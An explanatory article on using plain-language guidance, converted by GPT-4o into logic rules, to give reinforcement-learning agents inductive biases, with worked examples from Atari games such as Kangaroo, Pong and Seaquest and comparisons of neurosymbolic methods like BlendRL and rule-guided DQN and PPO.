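# Can guidance written in plain language replace expert-written rules for specifying how an agent behaves?

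## What is an inductive bias, and why have experts had to write it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. It needs no examples of correct behaviour, but it usually needs a great many trials, and it does not always learn the behaviour its designers wanted. For both reasons, people have long tried to give agents a head start with rules for what to do in particular situations. Experts used to write those rules in logic or in a programming language. Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to produce the rules from plain English, and some of them say this removes the need for the expert.

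### Learning from reward

The Atari 2600 game Kangaroo is a convenient example. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb ladders to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Other monkeys come down to punch her and throw coconuts at her, and she can punch back.

At any moment the game is in some *state*: where the mother, the ladders, the monkeys and the coconuts are. The agent picks an *action*, such as up, left or punch. The game moves to a new state and pays a *reward*, which here is the number of points just scored. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state, written π(a|s). Training tries to find the policy with the highest *return*, the long-run total of rewards:

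r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

The agent in this set-up is not told that Kangaroo is about a rescue. It has only the states and the points, and it earns points for punching monkeys and picking up fruit as well as for reaching the joey.

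### Why some bias is unavoidable

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour some behaviours over others independently of its training data. It can come from the design of a neural network, the choice of what the agent can observe, or rules that somebody supplied in advance. Every learner needs one, because an agent encounters only a limited number of states in training, while its policy must specify an action for every state it might meet. Many policies therefore fit the same experience equally well but choose different actions in other states, so something other than that experience has to determine which one the agent learns.

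Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, is about the simplest case. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read. One stage lists the objects on the screen, a second computes relations between them, such as distances, and a decision tree then picks the action. The researchers found that the tree for Pong compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle correlate at above 99%. The ball's image also flickers, which may have made the paddle the steadier signal.

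"Follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" prescribe nearly the same action in nearly every state that training reaches and earn nearly the same return, so more training of the same kind would not separate them. To distinguish them, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the readable agents and for ordinary deep networks. The networks' failure was harder to predict because the usual diagnostic, a map of which parts of the screen matter to the decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

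The researchers fixed this with a small change, deleting the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use and training again. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. The deletion was a pure inductive bias because it didn't change the game's rewards, but it required a person who knew what Pong is about and could edit the list.

Pong does not seem to be an exception. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, and tested agents trained on the originals. Even the most robust deep-learning agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Human volunteers, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15.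 Agents that perceive objects instead of pixels held up somewhat better, and the decision-tree agents kept their losses under 30% on nine games, but changes to the gameplay still hurt all the object-based agents on most games. A general preference for thinking in objects therefore helps, but it does not specify which objects matter.

In Kangaroo, unlike in Pong, the reward itself is the problem. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing up to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. These agents score well by human standards but don't complete the level. An agent that maximised its return perfectly would presumably do the same. The researchers got their readable agents to finish the level by adding a second reward based on the distance between the mother kangaroo and her joey.

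### Four ways to say what an agent should do

That extra reward is one way for a person to tell an agent what to do. Three others are common, and they differ most in what they require of the person.

| | What the person supplies | In Kangaroo | What the person has to be good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward function | A formula that gives a number for each state or action | A bonus that grows as the mother nears the joey | Foreseeing which behaviours the numbers will pay for |
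| Expert-encoded rules | Rules in a formal language, and code for the conditions in them | "Up, if the player is on a ladder", with a function that computes "on a ladder" | Logic, programming and the details of the environment |
| Learned reward function | Comparisons, demonstrations or comments, from which a program estimates the reward | A choice between two clips of play | Recognising good play, often many times over |
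| Guidance in ordinary language | Sentences | "Climb the ladder when you reach it" | Knowing the task and putting it into words |

Written rewards are harder to get right than they look. In the Atari game Skiing, the agent loses points every second and receives a large reward at the end for the gates it went through. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents with only this reward did worse than random play. With added rewards for approaching the flags and for speed, the readable agents reached human scores. To write those added rewards, someone had to work out that the flags were the goal and express that as a formula.

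Rules avoid some of this guesswork because they specify the action directly. An *action rule* has the form "take this action if these conditions hold". Each condition is a *predicate*, such as on_ladder(player, ladder), and each predicate needs a *valuation function* that computes how true it is in the current state, from 0 to 1. The rule is easy to read, but writing the valuation function takes expertise, because someone has to decide how many pixels from a ladder the player can be and still count as on it.

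Guidance in ordinary language requires none of that. Krening et al., in *Learning from Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, used explanations of the video game Super Mario such as "Mario should jump to collect coins", along with warnings about chasms. The teacher did not have to specify where an enemy stood in relation to Mario, but something still has to connect the word "enemy" to a shape on the screen.

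### The expert's part, from 1994 to 2023

The idea of a program that takes advice goes back to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) described an early working version for reinforcement learning. An observer watched the agent play and could offer advice at any time, written in a simple programming language. In one example, the advice was to move east and then north if an enemy was near to the west and an obstacle was near to the north. The system converted the advice into extra units in the agent's neural network, which estimated the value of each action. Training then continued and could refine the advice.

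Advice raised the agents' reward. In *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture notes on the 1994 experiments, Nandivada (2000) gives an average total reward of 1.32 for agents without advice and between 1.72 and 2.01 for agents with one of four pieces of advice, after equal amounts of training. The content of the advice also affected how the agents played, in ways that total reward alone would not show. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of enemies captured, from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice about what to do when surrounded gave the longest survival, but neither brought the highest reward. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik added that further advice, given later, could raise the reward again.

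The observer still had to write code, using terms such as "surrounded" that somebody had already defined for the machine. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to replace the code with English. Their test was a simulated robot soccer task in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents and earn a constant reward for every time step they keep it. One half of the project translated English into CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams, using rules learned from 500 CLANG statements paired with English versions. It got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right.

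The other half gave advice to the learner. If a rule's conditions held, the system added 2 to the agent's own estimate of the advised action's value, or subtracted 2 if the rule advised against the action. The agent could "unlearn" the advice by later shifting its own estimate the other way. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres helped consistently, as did advice to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field. Both improved how well the players eventually played but, oddly, neither made them learn faster. A rule against passing along the edges brought no consistent benefit, and combinations of rules typically did worse than single ones, perhaps because conflicting advice cancelled out. The experiments were small, with five runs for each piece of advice. The two halves had not yet been connected, and the rules given to the learner were in CLANG.

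Later work returned to logic. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) wanted policies that people could read and that would still work if the environment changed, and they noted that an inductive bias helps a policy generalise when it fits the problem. Their system, NLRL, expresses the whole policy as logic rules with adjustable weights. Truth values vary continuously from 0 to 1, so ordinary gradient training can tune the weights. NLRL generates candidate rules from templates, and it used the same templates for all the paper's tasks, which were stacking blocks and walking along a cliff. People wrote the templates, the code that turned each state into logical facts, and the code that turned the conclusions back into actions.

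Templates scale badly, since the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with NUDGE, a system that takes a trained neural network, builds rules one condition at a time, and keeps those whose choices best match the network's. This removes much of the work of writing rules by hand, but somebody must still supply the predicates that NUDGE combines, which the paper lists as a limitation. For the two Atari games in the paper, the researchers used rules prepared under an expert's supervision. The agent scored 6,259 in Asterix, compared with 124.5 for a standard deep network, and 21.4 in Freeway, compared with the network's 25.8. A search that rewards agreement with a neural network would probably also copy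 the network's shortcuts wherever the predicates can express them, so in Pong a person would still have to notice that the rules were about the wrong paddle.

### The claim that English is enough

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove what was left of the expert's job by having a language model write the predicates, rules and valuation functions. The paper describes this as "allowing users to effectively introduce inductive biases in natural language". For the game Kangaroo, the English instructions are to go up when on a ladder, go right when the ladder is to the right, and go left when it is to the left. All three apply only when the player and the ladder are on the same level, and none mentions the joey that the player has to rescue.

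The claim has two readings. On the first, English speeds up learning. The reward function still defines success, and the sentences help the agent find a good policy sooner. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) gave agents this kind of advice, though in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The advice steered which parts of a grid world the agent explored first. They proved that in environments without randomness the agent still ends up with an optimal policy, whatever the advice. One agent, told to step on every nail in the grid at a penalty of 10 points each, slowly recovered. Bad advice of this sort only delays learning, and good advice can delay it too. On one map, agents with detailed and sensible advice started far better than agents with none but took longer to reach the best policy.

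On the second reading, English determines what the agent is for, which is much more demanding. In a case like Pong, where two policies earn the same reward, a sentence only has to tip the balance between them. In Kangaroo, it has to guide the agent even though something else earns more reward. Kuhlmann and colleagues counted unlearning among the merits of their method, but here it is a danger, because a learner that can discard bad advice when it lowers the score can discard good advice in the same way. Measuring how quickly the score rises is enough on the first reading, but on the second somebody has to check whether the mother reaches her joey.

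## How does an English sentence become a rule an agent can act on?

Before an English sentence can speed up an agent's learning or change its final behavior, something has to turn it into a calculation that a program can repeat at every step of the game. Shindo and colleagues published most of BlendRL's prompts and much of the output, so a reader can follow one sentence from the game Kangaroo through the whole process: go right if the player is left of the ladder and on the same level.

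OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, translated the English into rules in three stages. It chose names for the conditions that rules could mention, then wrote the rules, then wrote Python code to compute how true each condition is. The agent plays without further help from GPT-4o.

### Naming the conditions

The prompt for predicates opens with a general request for GPT-4o to turn a task and a description of its objects into a set of predicates that can represent the task's state, using only simple concepts. Three worked examples follow, all from small games that the same research group had used for NUDGE, its earlier rule-learning system. In GetOut, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while dodging enemies, and the example answer is left_of, right_of and close_by. The answer for 3Fish, in which fish eat smaller fish, includes bigger_than, above and below. The answer for Heist,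 in which coloured keys open boxes of the same colour, includes same_color.

The prompt then describes Kangaroo in a short paragraph, beginning with the task of reaching the joey. It says that a player to the left of a ladder should go right, a player to the right of it should go left, and climbing requires being on a ladder on the same floor. The description ends with "Predicates:", which GPT-4o has to complete. The Kangaroo rules in the paper use the predicates on_ladder, same_floor, left_of, right_of, closeby and nothing_around.

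All three worked examples give the directions backwards. In the GetOut example, a player with the key on their left is supposed to go right to get it. This probably did little harm, because GPT-4o only had to pick out vocabulary at this point, and left_of is useful whichever way the player should go. The same mistake in an instruction for a rule would send the agent away from the ladder.

Rules can only use predicates on the list, so the list limits what guidance can express. If GPT-4o had not proposed same_floor, no predicate would have matched the words "on the same level". Delfosse and colleagues acknowledged that NUDGE has the same limit.

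### Writing the rule

For the rules themselves, the researchers first gave GPT-4o a template consisting of an action followed by the symbol ":-" and a comma-separated list of conditions. Each condition could concern an object, the player, or the player and one object. GPT-4o had to use the available predicates and return only the rule.

Five examples came next, each pairing an English sentence with a rule. The rules came from a NUDGE agent that had already learned to play GetOut, and the researchers added the English afterwards. One pair matches "Jump if an enemy is getting close by the player" with a rule whose action is jump and whose only condition is closeby(Player, Enemy). After the examples came the instructions for Kangaroo, and the sentence about going right produced this:

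```
right(X) :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
```

The *head* of the rule, before ":-", names the action, and the *body*, after it, lists the conditions. The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means "choose right if the player is to the left of a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder". Logicians call a rule with one conclusion and only positive conditions a *definite clause*.

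The rule stays close to the sentence. "On the same level" became same_floor, and "go right to the ladder" became right. The English already had the structure of a rule, with an action followed by two conditions, so GPT-4o mainly had to match the English phrases to the names on the list.

The format cannot directly express some things that are easy to say in English. It has no word for "not", so a negative condition needs its own predicate. One of the GetOut examples uses not_have_key, and the code for the submarine game Seaquest has a function called not_full_divers, which returns 1 minus the value of full_divers. The template also can't express a relation between two objects unless one of them is the player. "Don't climb if a monkey is on the ladder" would need a special predicate such as clear(Ladder), whose code checks for monkeys. A rule can refer to an earlier event only if the current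 state records it, as Seaquest's does with the number of divers collected.

### Giving the words a meaning

At this point left_of is only a name. The rules don't tie it to a position on the screen or even make it the opposite of right_of. In one illustration in the BlendRL paper, the starting facts put the player both to the left and to the right of the same ladder, and the rules then recommend going right, left and up all at once.

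The valuation functions give the predicates their meaning. In BlendRL, each is a short Python function that typically uses the coordinates of the player and an object. In the instructions that accompany BlendRL's code, Shindo and colleagues specify that the function must have the same name as the predicate. The shared name connects the word in the rule to the calculation.

A function for left_of can start from the horizontal gap d, which is the ladder's x-coordinate minus the player's. It then passes the gap through an S-shaped curve called the logistic function, or sigmoid:

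truth of left_of = σ((d − a) / s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant a is the gap at which the statement is half true, and s controls how gradually it goes from false to true. If a is 5 pixels and s is 10, a ladder 19 pixels to the player's right gives a value of 0.80, one 5 pixels to the right gives 0.50, and one 30 pixels to the left gives 0.03. The English sentence doesn't indicate what either constant should be.

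The printed function for left_of roughly follows this pattern, though the code has mistakes. It also multiplies the result by the probability that the ladder is present and by a check that the player and the ladder are on the same level. The rule then tests same_floor as well, so being on the same floor counts twice.

Despite its name, the on_ladder function checks only that the player and the ladder are close together horizontally. A ladder two floors up would pass if it were directly overhead, so the rule for climbing also needs same_floor. A reader who saw only the rule might well think same_floor was redundant and delete it.

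It is not entirely clear who wrote these functions. The BlendRL paper attributes them to GPT-4o, but the appendix that prints the code doesn't include a prompt for it, although the appendices on predicates and rules include theirs. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system that builds on BlendRL, gives a different account, in which a language model generated the rules but human experts wrote the valuation functions by hand. The two papers have the same first author. Perhaps GPT-4o produced drafts and the researchers corrected them, which would roughly fit both accounts, but neither paper mentions this. In any case, the evidence that a language model can take over the expert's work is stronger for the rules than for the code that gives the rules their meaning.

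### Filling in the variables

Player, Ladder and X are *variables*, or placeholders. Before the program can apply a rule, it has to replace them with particular things. If the screen shows two ladders, the rule about going right produces two copies:

```
right(img) :- left_of(player, ladder1), same_floor(player, ladder1).
right(img) :- left_of(player, ladder2), same_floor(player, ladder2).
```

X becomes img, which stands for the current image and does no other work. Restrictions on types keep out nonsense such as on_ladder(ladder1, ladder1).

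The variable Ladder lets one sentence cover every ladder in the game, but within each copy of the rule it always stands for the same object. If one ladder is on the player's floor but to the left, and another is to the right but upstairs, each satisfies one of the two conditions but neither satisfies both, so the rule does not apply.

If every condition were simply true or false, the rest would be easy. The program would start with the set G of facts about the current state and add every action whose conditions were all in the set:

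T(G) = G ∪ {A : some copy of a rule "A :- B₁, …, Bₙ" has all of B₁, …, Bₙ in G}

Logicians call this *forward reasoning* because it goes from facts to conclusions. One pass is enough for Kangaroo because each rule's conditions depend only on what is on the screen, not on another rule's conclusion.

But true-or-false reasoning can recommend several actions without ranking them, and its values can't be adjusted gradually during training. BlendRL therefore uses continuous truth values, as NLRL did.

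Each rule needs a copy for every suitable combination of objects, so the number of copies can become large. NUDGE used a method whose memory use grows with the number of copies multiplied by the number of possible facts. BlendRL stores a network of links between facts and the rule copies that use them, so its memory use grows only with the sum of the two numbers. On one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, NUDGE's method could run at most 100 games of Seaquest in parallel, while BlendRL's ran more than 500. Shindo and colleagues considered this reduction in memory use the key to training BlendRL successfully.

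### From truth values to an action

Suppose the mother kangaroo is on the same floor as a ladder and some way to the left of it. The BlendRL paper works through a similar state, with truth values of 0.9 for same_floor, 0.3 for on_ladder and 0.8 for left_of. We can add a value of 0 for right_of to include the rule for going left.

BlendRL first multiplies the truth values in each rule's body. The rule for "up" requires on_ladder and same_floor, so it gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The rule for "right" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the rule for "left" gets 0 × 0.9 = 0.

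Multiplication is a natural way to express "and", since a single false condition makes the product zero. But it also lowers the score of sentences with more conditions. A rule with four conditions, each 0.9 true, scores 0.66, while a rule with one such condition scores 0.9. Adding qualifications to an instruction therefore weakens it slightly, even in states where all the qualifications hold.

Next, BlendRL multiplies each product by the rule's weight, a number that training adjusts. One trained Kangaroo agent had weights of 0.73 for "up", 0.74 for "right" and 0.72 for "left". With these weights the scores become 0.197, 0.533 and 0.

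Several copies of a rule, or several different rules, may recommend the same action. BlendRL merges their scores with a smooth version of the maximum:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = τ · ln(exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(xₙ/τ))

When the constant τ is small, the result is close to the ordinary maximum. Suppose τ = 0.1 and a second ladder is far to the right but on another floor, with left_of at 0.9 and same_floor at 0.05. Its copy of the rule scores 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.74 = 0.033. Merging this with the first ladder's 0.533 gives 0.534, so the second ladder makes almost no difference. If it were just as suitable as the first, the merged score would be 0.602. In effect, the rule tests whether there is a suitable ladder, and a second one raises the score a little.

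The same formula merges the scores of different rules for the same action. An example in the paper has two rules for going up in Seaquest, one with a weight of 0.73 for when the oxygen is empty and one with a weight of 0.42 for when a diver is above. If the first condition is 0.5 true and the second is 0.9 true, the rules score 0.365 and 0.378. With τ = 0.1 the merged score is 0.441, noticeably more than either. With τ = 0.01 it is 0.380, barely more than the larger score. The choice of τ therefore determines how much two weak reasons can add up to, which the English also leaves unspecified.

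Finally, a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

π(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score of b) over all actions b

For the first state, with one ladder, the whole calculation looks like this:

| Action | Product of conditions | Rule weight | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 31% |
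| Right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.533 | 43% |
| Left | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 26% |

The paper's own example leaves out the weights and the rule for going left. Softmax then gives 39% for "up" and 61% for "right".

"Right" gets the highest probability, as the sentence intended, but "left" keeps 26% even though its condition is completely false. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so softmax can make one action at most about e, or 2.7, times as likely as another. If BlendRL does exactly what the paper describes, the logic policy turns a firm instruction into a fairly mild preference. The agent picks its action at random according to these probabilities, so it would often step the wrong way and move towards the ladder only gradually. BlendRL also mixes these probabilities with those of a neural network that takes the screen as input, so the rules do not have to produce good play alone.

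The agent follows "Go right to the ladder" without making a plan. It repeats the calculation from scratch at every step, and its behavior changes as the truth values change. When the mother arrives at the ladder, on_ladder might rise to 0.95 and left_of might fall to 0.1, with right_of also at 0.1. If same_floor stays at 0.9, the score for "up" becomes 0.62 and the scores for "right" and "left" fall to about 0.07. "Up" now has a probability of 47%, and "right" and "left" have 27% each. No rule contains the sequence "walk to the ladder, then climb it", but the agent tends to act in that order because arriving at the ladder makes a different rule score highest.

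### What the sentence cannot supply

All of this assumes that the program already knows where the player and the ladders are. BlendRL represents the state as a table with one row for each object and columns for properties such as horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and value. Seaquest's oxygen bar, for example, has a value but no orientation, so its orientation is set to 0. In BlendRL's experiments, this information came from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool built for Atari games. It lists each object's category, such as Player, along with its position, width and height. According to the documentation for OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode*, each entry also includes the object's previous position, which could support rules about movement.

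OCAtari can find objects by their colours, but its faster method reads them from the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes. To decode those bytes, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random programs and trained agents play the games while the colour-based method tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes whose values correlated with the objects' properties. They could also change a byte and see what moved on the screen. In Kangaroo, the player's position corresponds to several values in memory, with the height stored as a category instead of a coordinate, so a program has to convert it before anything like same_floor can work.

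This gives the agent an unusually accurate view of the game. For Kangaroo, the memory-based list matched the colour-based one with an F1 score of about 95%, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The average across seven games was 94%, compared with 77% and 32% for two neural networks that had to find objects in the image. An agent that relied on such a network, as a robot with a camera might, would be applying the same rules to much less accurate information.

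Errors in the list affect play. Shindo and colleagues tested trained BlendRL agents with the sentence, the rule and the valuation function unchanged, but hid each object from the list with a probability between 10% and 50%. Performance dropped significantly, partly because an agent could keep following its navigation rules when a nearby enemy was missing from the list.

OCAtari's list of objects omits many fixed parts of the scenery by design, and the mazes in Pacman and Ms. Pac-Man are not stored in the console's memory. An agent using this list could not follow the rule "Turn left if there is a wall ahead," even though the English is clear, because the list would contain no wall for the rule to refer to.

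The set of actions is also fixed in advance. Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo*, the documentation page for the version of the game that researchers use, lists 18 actions: do nothing, press the fire button, push the joystick in one of eight directions, or push and fire at once. Code written for each game has to map the head of every rule to one of these. In Seaquest, the heads up_air, up_rescue and up_to_diver all map to the same push of the joystick, each for a different reason.

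Neither "climb to the joey" nor "find a ladder" is one of the 18 actions, so someone has to break such goals down into directions before a rule can use them. In BlendRL, the person who wrote the instructions had already done this. The Kangaroo sentences specify up, right and left, so GPT-4o doesn't have to work out a route.

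## How does a rule change what the agent learns?

The rules in BlendRL produce a probability for every action before the agent has played any games. The agent then trains for 20 million steps. Where a rule enters the learning process determines whether the agent can drop it if it lowers the score, or whether it stays in force regardless. A rule that the agent can drop is enough to speed up learning, but not to keep the mother kangaroo climbing when punching monkeys earns more points.

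Researchers have mostly tested these methods with rules that people wrote in logic or that programs learned on easier tasks, but the same formulas would apply to a rule derived from plain language.

### Rules as part of the policy

A BlendRL agent acts on a weighted average of its neural network's policy and its logic policy:

π(a|s) = β · π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a|s)

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the neural network's share of control in the current state. In the Kangaroo example, the logic policy gave 43% to "right", 31% to "up" and 26% to "left". If β is 0.2 and the network puts all its probability on punching, the agent punches 20% of the time and goes right 34% of the time. As long as β stays at 0.2, the network cannot lower the probability of "right" below 34%, whatever it learns.

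Another set of rules determines β. For Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues gave GPT-4o two more English sentences: use the neural agent if a monkey or coconut is close by, and use the logic agent if nothing is around the player. Training adjusts the network and the weights of both the action rules and these blending rules together. It cannot add a rule or change a rule's conditions or action.

The trained weights for Seaquest are a little puzzling because they are all between 0.21 and 0.24. The six action rules cover surfacing for air, surfacing with a full load of divers and moving towards a diver in each of the four directions. Training evidently did not give surfacing for air more weight than following a diver to the left. With weights this low, softmax would produce only a very mild preference. If the conditions of a rule with a weight of 0.24 held completely and the other three directions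 had no support, the probability of moving in the rule's direction would rise from 25% to about 30%.

The weights of the blending rules ended up much further apart. The rules that give control to the network have weights of 0.98 when an enemy is close and 0.74 when a missile is close. Of the three that give control to the logic policy, the one for a full load of divers has a weight of 1.0, but those for a visible diver and for low oxygen have weights of only 0.02. The paper doesn't give the exact formula for turning these scores into β. If the program divides each side's score by the total, an enemy that counts as only 0.1 "close" would outweigh a fully visible diver and give the network 83% of the control. So the low-oxygen rule, which a human adviser would probably care about most, has very little influence on the trained agent.

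Yet the rules made a difference. In Seaquest, the rules alone scored 64 points, a neural network alone scored 837, and the two combined scored 4,204. The order in which the agent used them may partly explain this. Early in training, the agent relied mainly on its logic policy, which collected divers. As it got further into the game and met more enemies, control shifted to the network. A rule can therefore shape what an agent learns by bringing it to states it would not otherwise have reached, even if the rule later has little influence in those states.

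The average also affects what the network learns from each state. The size of the network's update depends on its share of control, so it learns very little in states where β is close to 0. To stop one side from taking over completely, Shindo and colleagues added a bonus to the training objective:

R = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

This quantity, an *entropy*, is largest (0.69) when β is 0.5 and falls to zero when either side has full control. Its coefficient is only 0.01, so the incentive is weak. It also protects only the logic policy's share of control, not the content of the rules. If training drove every action rule's weight to zero, the logic policy would still control the agent some of the time, but it would choose actions at random.

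Using rules to set β seems to matter more. When Shindo and colleagues replaced the blending rules with a second neural network, the average return fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest (on a different scale from the scores above). The network also tended to give nearly all the control to one of the two policies.

### A push on exploration and on action values

A designer can use rules to influence a single network while it trains, instead of keeping a separate logic policy. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) does this with a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates a *Q-value* for each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. During training, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value.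 The value of ε starts high and shrinks as the estimates improve.

The rules affect both kinds of choice. Each action gets a weight w(a), which is ρ if the rules suggest the action and 1 − ρ if they don't. The constant ρ expresses the designer's confidence in the rules, and Veronese and colleagues set it to 0.8. When the agent explores, it picks actions in proportion to these weights. With five actions, one of them suggested, the suggested action gets 50% and the others 12.5% each, instead of 20% for all. When the agent relies on its estimates, it first rescales them:

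Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) · (1 + ε · w(a))

At the start, when ε is 1, the factor is 1.8 for a suggested action and 1.2 for any other, so another action ranks above a suggested one only if its estimate is more than 50% higher. Once ε has fallen to 0.3, an estimate 17% higher is enough. The rules don't change the formula that updates the estimates, so they affect which experiences the agent collects but not how it learns from them.

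The rescaling discourages a suggested action if its estimate is negative. For example, a factor of 1.8 lowers an estimate of −10 to −18, which makes the agent less likely to choose that action. This weakness mostly doesn't show in the two test environments because their rewards are never negative, but many games and most real tasks have penalties.

In the DoorKey environment, the agent moves through a grid, where it has to pick up the key that matches a door's colour, open the door and reach a goal square. It sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it. In the OfficeWorld environment, it has to fetch items or visit rooms without stepping on decorations. Both environments reward the agent only for completing the task, and the reward is larger if it finishes quickly. The rules came from easier versions of the tasks. The DoorKey rules came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key, and the rules for delivering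 coffee and mail in OfficeWorld covered only the coffee.

Veronese and colleagues compared their agent with rules to a plain DQN and to a DQN that got extra rewards from a reward machine, which tracks progress through a task. On an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with one key, all three did about equally well. With two or four keys, the agent with rules earned more than twice the average return of the plain DQN. On 16 × 16 grids, it was the only one with an acceptable return with one or two keys, and all three failed with four. In OfficeWorld, the agent with rules finished with the highest average return on both tasks. Checking the rules added at most about 5% to training time.

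The rescaled Q-values alone performed almost as well as the full method, while biased exploration alone helped less but gave a faster start. Confidence close to 1 hurt performance, and so did confidence of 0.5 or below. The second result is expected because the formula gives every action the same weight at 0.5 and steers the agent away from what the rules suggest below 0.5.

Retuning the plain DQN for the harder tasks might have closed some of the gap. Veronese and colleagues tuned it on the easiest tasks and kept the same settings for the harder ones to test whether rules could spare people the retuning.

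### A factor in the policy, or a term in the loss

BlendRL trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts action probabilities directly in small steps rather than choosing actions by their Q-values. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) tests two ways of adding rules to PPO.

The first, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the network's probability for each suggested action by 1 + λε, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. λ is the confidence in the rules, at most 1, and ε shrinks to zero during training, so the factor is never more than 2. An action with a probability of 10% can rise to 18%, but one with 0.1% rises only to about 0.2%. This means the rules can't keep an action in use when the network gives it a probability near zero, as they can in BlendRL, which adds the rules' policy to the network's.

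The second method, H-PPO-SymLoss, leaves the agent's choices alone and changes how it learns from them. It builds a reference policy π_ref from the rules, with a weight of η for suggested actions and 1 − η for the rest, and adds a term to the training objective:

L_sym = average of min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where r = π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)

The *advantage* A measures how much better an action turned out than the agent predicted, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. PPO's own objective has the same form, except that it compares the new policy with the agent's previous policy.

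Suppose η is 0.8 and the rules suggest one of five actions, so π_ref is 0.5 for that action and 0.125 for each of the others. If the suggested action turns out well, the extra term pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.6, which is 1.2 times 0.5. If one of the other actions turns out equally well, the term pushes its probability up only to 0.15. When an action turns out badly, the term pushes its probability down, stopping at 0.4 for the suggested action and 0.1 for any other. The term therefore never raises the probability of an action that has just failed. It also does nothing for an action the agent hasn't tried, because there is no outcome to learn from.

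That limitation shows up in the results. Murari and colleagues compared both methods with plain PPO and with PPO plus rewards from a reward machine on DoorKey, OfficeWorld and WaterWorld, again using rules from easy versions of the tasks. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball and has to touch coloured balls in the right order. On the largest DoorKey grid, with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return. It also did best on the harder WaterWorld tasks, although its rules covered only one of the two or three colour sequences. H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO on the middle WaterWorld task and was ineffective on the hardest, where an agent rarely succeeds by chance. In the harder OfficeWorld tasks, H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first but levelled off, at a return of about 0.65 when it had to deliver both coffee and mail, and H-PPO-SymLoss overtook it.

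Murari and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently beat the baselines, but this holds only if one picks the better method for each task. Their results suggest that biasing the agent's choice of actions helps it find a solution, and that adding a term to the loss helps it converge on one.

### A mask that forbids actions

Both papers keep their confidence settings below 1. Murari and colleagues note that at η = 1 the search over actions would become incomplete. A *mask* deliberately goes that far and gives some actions a probability of zero:

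π(a|s) = ν(s, a) · exp(z_a) / sum of ν(s, b) · exp(z_b) over all actions b

The network gives each action a score, and masking rules out the actions that aren't allowed in the current state. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores. Each has a 25% chance of being chosen, and masking one raises the other three to 33%. If the agent then takes an allowed action and receives a reward, training raises that action's score and lowers the scores of the other two allowed actions. The masked action's score doesn't change, so the agent learns nothing about that action.

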